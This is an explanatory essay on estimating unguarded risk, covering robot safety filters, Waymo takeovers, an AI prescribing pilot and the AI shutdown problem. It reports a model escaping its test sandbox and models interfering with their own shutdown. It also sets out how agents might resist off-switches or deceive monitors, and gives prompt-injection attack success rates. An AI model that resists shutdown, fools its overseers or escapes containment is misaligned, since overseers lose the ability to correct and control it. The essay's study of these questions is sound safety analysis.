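Most of the safety seems to come from distillation. In the team of three robots, all three methods that used it had no collisions, and in the team of 16, distillation alone had the fewest. The reinforcement learning part, IQL, mattered more for getting robots to their goals. In the larger team, 99.6% of robots reached their goals when IQL was added, compared with 92.6% for distillation alone.

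Penalties did much worse than distillation. A rival method, CBF-RL, used SAC with the same filter but also rewarded the policy for obeying the filter's rule and penalized interventions. In the three-robot task, its robots still collided in 44% of episodes, and only 11.4% of them reached their goals. The penalties discouraged robots from approaching anything, but they can't get through a crowded crossing without doing so.

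Policies trained with IQL and distillation had no collisions in 1,800 episodes on the same kinds of scene as in training, with one or three robots that sensed only their surroundings. If the episodes were equally difficult and independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600. Policies that received the whole scene did worse, with collisions in 7–8% of episodes on the hardest layouts. In 17 of 18 flights with small real quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact.

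Gadipudi and colleagues also proved that imitating the filter closely enough limits the chance of a collision, at least for robots that control their speed directly. The proof assumes that the deployed robots don't encounter any kind of situation much more often than it appeared in training. There is no reason to expect this to hold for a team of 16 when the policy was trained with three, and the results for the larger team illustrate that distillation works only in situations its training examples cover.

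Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, taught a policy the filter's corrections in a different way. They trained a racing controller by alternating between updates that made it imitate example driving and updates that pulled its actions toward the nearest safe ones. With no filter at run time, the controller had a violation in 1% of episodes, compared with 15% for plain imitation, and it was no slower. This shows that a filter can improve a design, but not how much an ordinary filter hides, because the comparison wasn't with a policy that had lost its filter. Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that the conditions of their mathematical analysis didn't hold in the racing task.

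### Why the filter might as well stay

A policy that is dangerous without its filter may still be the right one to train. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that training behind a suitable filter need not reduce long-run performance. Many researchers had expected a loss, because a policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep triggering it.

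The proof concerns a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. Only safe actions get through, so no policy behind the filter can do better than the best safe policy. The best safe policy scores the same with or without the filter, because the filter never changes its proposals. The highest possible score behind the filter therefore equals the best safe policy's score. An algorithm that finds a policy with that score has matched the best safe policy, provided the policy keeps the same filter.

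The result separates safety from performance completely. Engineers can build the filter once, and then train policies for many different tasks without mentioning safety in the reward. It needs several assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists, and the policy uses it both in training and afterwards.
- Every training episode starts from a state in which the filter can keep the system safe.
- The environment and the rewards follow the same rules throughout.
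- The training algorithm would find the best policy if it ran for long enough.

A filter that also blocks some safe actions could lower the best achievable score, so Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available.

The experiments used a simulated car with two tasks. One version of the filter checked each proposal by simulating whether the car could still reach a known safe state afterwards. It allowed no violations in five training runs of each task, and the policies scored as well as or better than those trained without a filter. This filter could guarantee safety because a car is always safe once it stops, which isn't true of an aircraft. A second version used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods did.

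The SAC policy's 98.3% is consistent with this. For the robot near the wall, proposals of 1 and 5 meters per second are equally good with the filter on, so a policy that always proposes 5 can be optimal in the proof's sense, even though it would hit the wall without the filter. The theorem applies to the policy and filter together, so it doesn't show that the policy is good on its own.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, make the strongest practical case for a permanent filter. They trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, trains a filter, then trains the policy with the filter on and keeps it on during play. They compared S2C with four methods that teach safety and the task together, and also tried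 adding the S2C filter to the policies those methods produced.

In the symmetric version of the game, S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided a violation in 90.0%. The best rival won 56.0%. Adding the filter afterwards raised the rivals' safety by as much as 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. In another version, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter afterwards cut one rival's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without improving its safety.

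So a policy can be badly suited to having a filter added or removed after training. Wu and colleagues say that S2C's policies learned to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding moves that would trigger unnecessary corrections. They also think the filter helped the robots discover feints and sudden turns earlier, because it braked or steadied a robot that was getting into trouble. If they are right, part of the robot's skill comes from the filter, and removing it would probably make the robot less safe and worse at the game.

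*FAITH* (2026) applies a similar approach to more complex systems. It leaves safety out of the task reward, and the policy adapts to the filter's interventions as it trains.

S2C's main weakness is its imperfect filter. One game in ten still ended in a violation, and Wu and colleagues say that guarantees for imperfect filters remain an open problem. In trials against a human opponent, the robot stayed safe in eight of ten games as attacker and nine of ten as defender. It did better in both roles than the rival that came closest overall, but ten games are too few to estimate a risk precisely.

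### Present, correct and within its limits

The researchers who remove the filter and those who keep it mostly disagree about what will happen after training. A policy's own quality hardly affects safety if its filter will always be present, always be correct, and only face the conditions it was built for. If any of these assumptions might fail, the policy's risk without the filter matters.

Two policies can have identical safety records while a filter is working but very different ones if it is occasionally off. Suppose the filter prevents every collision when it is on, but is off in one episode out of 100, perhaps because a network connection fails. A policy that collides in 98.3% of unfiltered episodes will then collide in about 1% of all episodes, while a policy that collides in 1% of unfiltered episodes will collide in 1 of every 10,000.

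A filter can also be in place and still fail. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested filters on robot policies that handle objects, using an exact simulator to predict the result of each action. Filtering made the robots safer in all eight comparisons, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one comparison, however, the share of safe episodes rose only from 40.4% to 63.4%. More than a third were still unsafe despite perfect predictions, and a better policy would have needed less filtering.

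Distillation helps less here than when the filter is absent. If a filter treats obstacles as smaller than they are, a policy that imitates it will also pass too close to them. Running the policy and filter together would then give little extra protection, as with the database agent and filter that both read the same out-of-date configuration file.

A filter is built for certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that is certified safe within this domain whether its setting is strict or permissive. The setting affects only performance there, since a strict filter interrupts a good policy too often. Outside the domain, the filter may still prevent many accidents, but it no longer has a guarantee. The paper proposes making the filter stricter when there is less reason to trust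 the policy. That seems sensible, but it requires a way to measure trust that doesn't rely on the filter's own successes.

A car that can always stop, in a setting its engineers understand well, comes fairly close to meeting all three conditions, so training its policy behind a permanent filter is reasonable. Requiring the policy to be safe without its fallback too could waste effort or reduce performance. A large team of robots that depends on a central computer and a good connection is much further from meeting the conditions, so its developers have more reason to want policies that are safe on their own.

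Developers can avoid masking without settling this in advance by switching the filter off in a simulator, where collisions do no harm, and counting them. For the SAC policy, 300 episodes were far more than enough. This is harder when no simulator is realistic enough to trust, because developers then have to estimate the unguarded risk from a record made with the guard on.

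## Estimating the unguarded risk from a guarded record

The number of harms in guarded runs isn't enough to determine how risky the design would be without its guard. One harm in 1,000 runs could come from a design that causes harm at that rate with a guard that stops nothing, or from a design that would cause harm in one run in ten with a guard that misses 1% of those harmful runs. Another million runs would make the estimate of the guarded risk more precise, but both explanations would still fit it.

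To separate the design's contribution from the stopping rule's, engineers need to know how often the rule acted and what would have happened if it hadn't. The logs usually record how often it acted, but someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### A record of 1,000 runs

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 runs behind a guard. The guard stops 40 of them, and one of the other 960 ends in harm. Engineers then replay the 40 stopped runs on a copy of the system with the guard off, and 25 end in harm. So 26 of the 1,000 runs were heading for harm, and

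unguarded risk = (25 + 1) / 1,000 = 2.6%,

miss rate = 1 / 26 = 3.8%.

The other 15 stops were false. As there were 974 harmless runs, the false-stop rate is about 1.5%.

All of this depends on the replay. If the copy lacks some of the customer's real data, for example, a command that would have destroyed something may look harmless. The estimates change like this:

| Stopped runs that would have ended in harm | Unguarded risk | Miss rate |
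|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 25 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 40 | 4.1% | 2.4% |

The guarded risk is 0.1% in every row, so an error in the replay shifts credit between the agent and the guard. The guard gets too much credit if the replay is pessimistic, and the agent gets too much if it is optimistic, which is a good reason not to let either team run it alone. Even without a replay, we can tell from the 40 stops that the unguarded risk in these runs is between 0.1% and 4.1%, provided that someone noticed every harm in the runs the guard didn't stop.

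Chance also makes the miss rate much more uncertain than the unguarded risk. With 26 dangerous runs in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded risk is about 1.7% to 3.8%. The miss rate rests on a single miss, so its interval runs from 0.1% to 20%. This record is therefore decent evidence about the agent but not about the guard. To learn more about the guard, engineers could feed it dangerous runs on purpose.

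Without the one harm, the record would be clean, but the guarded risk still wouldn't be zero. If each run has a probability p of harm, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it means that after 1,000 clean runs we can be 95% confident that the guarded risk is below 0.3%.

That figure is consistent with a much higher unguarded risk. If the guard misses 10% of dangerous runs, the unguarded risk could be as high as 3%, and if it misses 1%, as high as 30%. So a clean record is weaker evidence for a design when the guard is better.

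By the same reasoning, if the guard had caught all of 25 dangerous runs, its miss rate could still be about 11%. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 dangerous runs without a miss. This reasoning assumes that the runs are independent and that nothing important changes between them, so the count should start again after a major update to the agent.

### Simulating what follows a takeover

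Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, has replayed its guard's actions on a large scale. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator behind the wheel, ready to take over. Once an operator takes over, the road record can't show whether the software would have crashed. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company estimated this:

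1. Start a simulation with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and let the software respond to the recorded sensor data.
2. Check whether the car's simulated path overlaps the recorded path of anyone else on the road. If it doesn't, count no contact.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
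4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step matters because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the car starts slowing for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and resumes speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. In a simulation where the car keeps slowing, that driver's recorded path would run through the car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

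In simulation, 27 takeovers led to contact and more than 99.9% did not, which implies over 27,000 takeovers in total. Counting each one as a prevented collision would exaggerate the operators' contribution at least a thousandfold.

The operators also failed to prevent 19 contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. So the software's unguarded rate was 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about 7.5 per million, and the guarded rate was about 3.1. (The paper's own totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They include one collision in a car with no operator, and they count two real contacts as simulated because the takeover had made them milder.)

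Operators appear to have prevented 59% of contacts, but the share varied widely by type of collision. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 really happened, nearly all because another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, which an operator can do little to prevent. Of the 15 angled collisions, which typically occur at intersections, only one really happened and the other 14 were simulated. Angled collisions also tend to be more severe, and five of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated. The same operators would therefore deserve more credit in a city with more dangerous intersections.

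Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive. Some results depend on a judgment about what another driver would have done. In one event, a car was coming the wrong way late at night. The simulated Waymo stopped in its lane, and the researchers counted a collision at 29 miles per hour because they assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to avoid it.

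With so many takeovers, even a small error rate would matter. If the simulator wrongly cleared one takeover in 1,000, it would have overlooked at least 27 contacts, as many as it found. Outsiders can't easily check the error rate, because the models of human reactions belong to Waymo. The company did try to avoid one possible bias. Engineers had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions of the software, so it simulated each event with the version the car was running at the time.

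The simulated rate can be compared with the rate in driving without an operator. Waymo's cars had driven 65,000 miles without one by September 2020, with one collision. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, the expected number was about 0.5, so the result fits the estimate but would also fit a rate several times higher or lower. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) holds that neither simulation nor driving is enough by itself. Waymo uses a closed course to check, for instance, that a simulated car brakes as hard as a real one.

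### Turning the guard off

Running a design with no guard from the start removes the need to guess what would have happened if the guard had not intervened. As with the simulated robots, this is acceptable where mistakes do no damage, and AI developers do something similar with language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a test in which Mythos had to run a campaign on simulated social media to discourage people from voting. Mythos's median score was 29.5 out of 32.

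This score is worrying, but it isn't an estimate of the unguarded risk. The targets were simulated users played by Claude, so the test can't show whether real people would have been persuaded. Anthropic also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, with less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, which changes the design itself. The finished model refused to take part, so the score is better evidence of what someone could do after getting past those refusals.

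Containment can fail as well. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Mythos exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to isolate it, and read files outside it. The company rated the incident low in severity, but a test without a guard depends entirely on containment for its safety.

A more direct method is to run the same model on the same tasks with its safeguards on and off. Developers do this for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. VentureBeat reports, from Anthropic's document on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, that attacks on the model's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. The safeguards therefore missed about 1.6% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

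The miss rate can be very different against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a miss rate of 73%. The models and tasks differ, so the two results don't show how much the safeguards improved. But even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

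Every test case contains an attack, so none of these percentages is the chance that an ordinary browsing session goes wrong. If one ordinary session in 10,000 contained an attack, a 31.5% attack success rate would mean an unguarded risk of about 3 in 100,000 sessions. The percentages also depend on which attacks are used. Anthropic developed the attacks for its browser tests against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models, which may do well partly because nobody designed the attacks for them.

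Tests without safeguards may also become harder for outsiders to run. Anthropic now requires external testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, as part of stricter security. When these classifiers detect risky material about hacking or biology, they can hand the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 this way in 7,124 trials:

| Model that answered | Trials | Successful attacks |
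|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5,471 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8, after a classifier stepped in | 1,653 | 1 |

We don't know how Fable 5.1 would have handled the 1,653 trials that went to the older model. It might have resisted every attack or fallen for all of them, so attackers' success rate against it without the classifiers could be anywhere from 0.06% to 23%. The true rate is probably near the low end, because these classifiers didn't screen for hidden instructions. Anthropic could narrow the range by running those trials with the classifiers off and publishing the results.

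### Withdrawing the guard in stages

Sometimes the only realistic test is the real job. Developers can then weaken the guard gradually, starting with a few cases where mistakes are unlikely to be serious. Utah is trying this with an AI system from a company called Nolla Health, which prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can only choose from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne. These limits stay in place throughout, while the physicians' role shrinks:

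- For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
- In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews only a sample.

ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the sample is weekly, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a monthly sample of 10%, plus every case with a side effect. ABC News also reports that two physicians independently review each of the earliest prescriptions. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

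In the first stage, the rate of physician corrections shows how often the guard acts. It corresponds to the 40 stops in the earlier example, not the 25 that would have ended in harm. A physician might replace one cream with another that works equally well, or might be wrong, and nobody can observe what the rejected prescription would have done. Agreement is also imperfect evidence of safety, because a busy physician may approve whatever the AI suggests, and the physician and the AI could both miss the same problem.

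The correction rate is much more useful with two independent reviewers. If two physicians disagree with each other in 5% of cases, an AI that disagrees with each of them in 5% may be no worse than a third physician. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks companies in its pilots to publish the rate of disagreement between the AI and people alongside a measured rate of disagreement among people.

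One hundred patients is a small sample for testing a 95% standard. If each patient gets one prescription, an AI that physicians would correct 5% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of failing, and one they would correct 10% of the time has a 6% chance of passing. The requirement of no serious adverse events is an even weaker test. By the rule of three, 100 cases without such an event are consistent with a rate of up to 3%, and that is the rate when a physician approves each prescription.

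The second stage should produce better evidence about the AI, because patients receive its prescriptions before anyone checks them. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the rate is probably below 0.6%. That rate still isn't quite the unguarded risk, because a reviewer can stop a treatment after a few days and patients can message a physician at any time. In the third stage, a 10% sample would leave out about nine in ten bad prescriptions, so the state would depend heavily on patients reporting side effects.

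Who does the checking also matters. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its own activities, and the agreement isn't a state endorsement. Nolla's chief medical advisor is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar weakness. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers its first five months of results, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those physicians may well have been right to agree, but a sample reviewed by physicians with no stake in the company would be more convincing.

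### Reading a narrow escape

Even with good estimates of what the guard prevented, people may draw the wrong conclusion. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) examines events that escaped failure partly by chance. In one experiment, participants, some of whom worked for NASA, rated the manager of a space mission about as highly when the mission had narrowly escaped failure as when it had simply succeeded, and much lower when it had failed.

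In other experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same failure data but gave only some of them an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it were more willing to choose the riskier option and seemed to feel safer.

*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin that found the same tendency when people interpret near misses as disasters that didn't occur. A manager who reads "40 incidents blocked, no data lost" could easily make this mistake. The experiments were about disasters avoided by luck, though, not by a reliable guard. After seeing the guard work, the manager can reasonably feel safer about the whole system, but not about the design.

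How far a stop should lower our opinion of the design depends on how much more often a bad design would cause one. Suppose the company in the 1,000-run example thinks a new agent is equally likely to be good, with 1% of its runs heading for harm, or bad, with 5%. The guard has the same error rates as before. After a single stop, the probability that the agent is bad should change from 50% to:

| What the company learns about the stop | Probability that the agent is bad |
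|---|---|
| Only that it happened | 72% |
| The run would have ended in harm | 83% |
| The run was harmless | 49% |

A confirmed save is strong evidence against this agent, while a false stop is almost no evidence either way. Prior expectations also matter. If the company expected 10 dangerous runs in 1,000, seeing 26 should lower its opinion of an agent, but if it expected 50, seeing 26 should raise its opinion.

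Some interventions even count in a design's favor. If Nolla's AI declines to prescribe for acne that looks severe and refers the patient to a physician, it has recognized its own limits. Logging this referral the same way as a physician's correction would penalize the AI for good judgment.

Comparing designs by how often their guards act also requires the guards to be the same. In Gray Swan's tests, classifiers sent 60% of trials to an older model when the design was Fable 5, and 23% when it was Fable 5.1. Anthropic also adjusted the classifiers between the two releases to block fewer harmless requests, so the drop may have little to do with the model.

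## When the design can affect its own guard

A capable AI system may be able to hide the harm it does and persuade its overseers not to stop it. It could behave well whenever it detects a test, mislead the people or programs that watch it, or disable its off-switch. A drug can't affect its monitoring in these ways. Flecainide was just as dangerous when nobody was counting deaths, and it couldn't hide them from the board that monitored its trial.

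Suppose 10% of a company's designs are bad, and a bad design causes a disaster every time unless the guard stops it. The other 90% never cause one. If the guard misses 1% of failures, the guarded risk is

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%.

Now suppose the bad designs also work against the guard, so that it misses half of the failures they cause. The guarded risk becomes

0.10 × 0.50 = 5%,

which is 50 times higher, although the unguarded risk is 10% in both cases. The company might not notice the difference. If its engineers test the guard on staged failures from a design that doesn't resist, they will measure a miss rate of 1% and report a guarded risk of 0.1%.

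More generally, let U be a design's unguarded risk and M the guard's miss rate for that design. Averaged over all the designs the company might have built,

guarded risk = average U × average M + covariance of U and M.

The covariance is positive when the guard is worst at stopping the riskiest designs. If the guard would miss 1% of a good design's failures, the average miss rate is 5.9% and the first term is only about 0.6%. The covariance adds the other 4.4 percentage points, which the simple formula leaves out. Ratio shares of credit also fail because they require the same miss rate for every design.

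### Common causes and Chernobyl

A design and its guard can fail together for reasons that don't involve intelligence, as when the database agent and filter read the same out-of-date configuration file. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more guards may not prevent it. Suppose a tank has two shutoff valves, and each sticks on 1% of demands. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of grease, both stick about once in 1,000 demands, roughly ten times as often as if they failed independently. Adding a third valve with the same grease would barely reduce that rate.

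At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the reactor's design made the emergency shutdown dangerous. Graphite slowed the neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going, and water carried away heat. Because the water also absorbed neutrons, the reaction tended to speed up when the water boiled. Operators controlled the power with rods that absorbed neutrons, and in an emergency they could press a button that sent nearly all the rods into the core.

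Most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When operators fully withdrew a rod, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with more than a meter of water beneath it. When the rod started back down, the graphite displaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core got stronger for the first few seconds.

On April 26, 1986, during a test of the plant's backup power, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods to keep the reactor running at low power. They pressed the button at 1:23:40 a.m. Within seconds the power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor. Boiling water also contributed, and experts have disagreed about how much of the surge the rods caused. But the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers concluded in 1992 that the rods' design was one of the main factors.

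The button had worked many times before on reactors of this type, because operators normally kept more rods partly inserted. Its good record in ordinary conditions was little evidence of how it would work when the reactor was least stable. Engineers had noticed the effect in 1983, when they started up a similar reactor in Lithuania, but nobody fixed it in time. After the accident, Soviet engineers modified the rods in the remaining reactors. It's hard to say whether they improved the design or the guard, because the same rods were part of both.

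Chernobyl's operators got into that state by accident. An AI system that was working against its guard could look for the equivalent.

### Why an AI might resist shutdown

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A goal that an agent can't achieve once it is off is enough to make the agent resist shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

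Some frontier models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests that Thorstad reviews in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, because nothing serious was at stake in the most comprehensive study and clearer instructions eliminated the behavior in three leading models. This is somewhat reassuring, but a guard that depends on careful wording isn't very strong.

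The computer scientist Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in 2015. They wanted AI systems to be "corrigible", which by Thorstad's summary means that a system should:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, that break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it develops

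Simple fixes tend to go wrong. In an example of Hudson's, an agent must cross a grid to reach a target. On the way it passes a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the chance of a request is 40%, and the detour to the button takes away 1 point. The agent gets the most points, 10, by going straight to the target and refusing any request. If its designers forbid refusals, it gets an average of 6 points by going straight and 9 by taking the detour, so it disables the requests first. If they instead give it a large reward for shutting down, it keeps returning to the tile until a request arrives.

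The designers could penalize pressing the button as well. Hudson points out that this works only if they can list every way of blocking a request, and a capable agent may find ways they missed.

### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described conditions under which an agent would choose to leave its off-switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

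Suppose a robot assigns an action an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the person will stop the robot whenever the action would do harm. Waiting is worth 6 more than acting because the person's decision about the off-switch gives the robot information it lacks.

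This reasoning gets weaker if people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which is better than acting if e is below about 43%. But a robot that is 98% sure the action is good should wait only if the person is wrong less than about 6% of the time. A very confident robot has little reason to defer to a fallible person, and its confidence may be misplaced.

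The more basic assumption is that the robot already shares the person's goals. Hudson calls achieving this a difficult open problem. A robot with different goals may treat the person's objection only as an obstacle. The off-switch game therefore describes how a largely good design could also be easy to correct, but it offers little protection against a design with the wrong goal.

### Thornley's theorems and the replies to them

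In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed the shutdown problem to designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about why this is difficult. The first, as Thorstad presents it, makes these assumptions about the agent:

- Its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available.
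- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes more.
- It doesn't mind shifts in probability between outcomes it likes equally.
- It plans by working backward from what it expects to do later.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what follows.

Suppose the chance of a press is 30% if the agent leaves the button alone, 5% if it interferes and 95% if it tries to press the button itself. If staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, these options are worth 7, 9.5 and 0.5, so the agent interferes. An agent that preferred to be off would try to press the button. According to the theorem, any agent that meets these conditions and prefers one outcome to the other will try to influence the button. Thornley's other theorems suggest that such agents will often do so even if they must give up something else they value, and that more patient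 agents will give up more.

Thorstad objects that the theorem covers what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A request can also change what an agent believes. Suppose staying on is worth 10 if all goes well, and the agent sees a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Staying on is then worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that chance to 5%, staying on is worth about −40, and the agent should want to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes may also object to tampering with the button after a request, which would violate the last of Thornley's assumptions.

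His reply to the coffee argument is similar. Staying on helps with many goals, but an agent may have several, including human welfare. An agent that gave enough weight to human welfare wouldn't keep running if that would lead to a catastrophe.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar make a different argument, about what agents learn from training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behavior in training. Then, for each reward function that favors shutting down in a new situation, there is an equally likely one that favors some state the agent can keep returning to. With nine such states to choose from, the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is at most about one in ten. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained models carry lessons over to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake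 is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Thorstad makes a good case that these arguments don't show that catastrophic AI would be hard to shut down. Someone would also have to show that powerful agents are likely to be indifferent to human wishes, or badly mistaken about them. But most of his replies describe an agent that cares what people want. If 90% of designs are like that, the guard is there for the other 10%, and Thorstad says little about how those would behave.

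### Three proposals

Researchers have proposed several ways to make an AI system accept shutdown. Most of them change the design, but they help mainly by making the guard work better. If a change stopped all the bad designs in the opening example from resisting, the guarded risk would fall from 5% to 0.1%, while the unguarded risk would stay at 10%. Engineers who tested the new design with its guard off would see no improvement.

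Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer collecting three coins in five steps to collecting two coins in five steps, but it has no preference between either of these and any two-step history. It therefore has no reason to prolong its run.

In experiments that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in this way on small grids, where moving onto a button delays the end of the game. They measured neutrality as

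−Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability that the agent's run lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47. They measured usefulness as the share of coins the agent collects out of those it could have collected in the time it had. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

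Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness conceals a loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 99 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run. A neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 50 coins, yet its usefulness is still 100%. Adding coins to the long run can make the loss arbitrarily large.

Some of that loss is intended, because an agent that will give up coins rather than delay its shutdown is doing what its trainers wanted. The same loss would be a drawback in ordinary work, where a careful repair may take longer than a quick one. Hudson adds that such agents might not be fully corrigible anyway, because they would treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. The proposal improves only how the design responds to the guard, so a neutral agent with a harmful goal would still pursue that goal for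 as long as it ran.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) explores giving an AI system the primary goal of being off. If it fails at that, its second goal is to be helpful. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, with an off-switch between them. Its developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability also gives the system a way to reach the switch. For example, they might set up a website that shuts the system down after a single visit, and tell the system about it. If the system gained free access to the internet, it would visit the site and shut down.

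The proposal changes both the design and the guard. The weak sandbox works like a tripwire that the AI wants to trigger, so the AI has no reason to avoid detection. Unlike an ordinary off-switch, the sandbox doesn't rely on a person to notice the danger and act. Thornley's conditions rule the proposal out because they require that an agent not cause its own shutdown, but Thorstad drops that requirement.

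Conitzer lists many ways it could fail. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. Developers might leave a dangerous ability out of the tripwire. They might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, until the system was too capable for the outer sandbox to contain. That last problem affects any stopping rule, since a rule gives little protection if people loosen it after each stop.

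**Goals that accept correction.** Hudson's method modifies an existing goal. It first allows the agent to refuse updates, including shutdown requests, at no cost, so that the agent gains nothing by blocking them in other ways. It then scores each action as if the agent had refused, even if it accepts:

new score = value of the action if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them.

Here δ is a small bonus, and the agent cares only about its immediate score. With δ = 0.1, the values for the agent on the grid become:

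| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request on the way. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance before an update arrives. In experiments, the method produced corrigible behavior on grids and in language models, where it used only prompts.

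If this holds up in larger systems, Thorstad's worry about lost performance would apply much less. But the proof covers agents that already have the transformed goal, and developers would still have to train a model to have it. Hudson wants correctable agents partly because that kind of training can go wrong. The method also doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when it gives up nothing by doing so. And it works on almost any goal, including harmful ones, which the agent would pursue until someone corrected it. Like indifference, the method makes the guard more effective but leaves the unguarded risk about the same.

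### Designing as if the guard were absent

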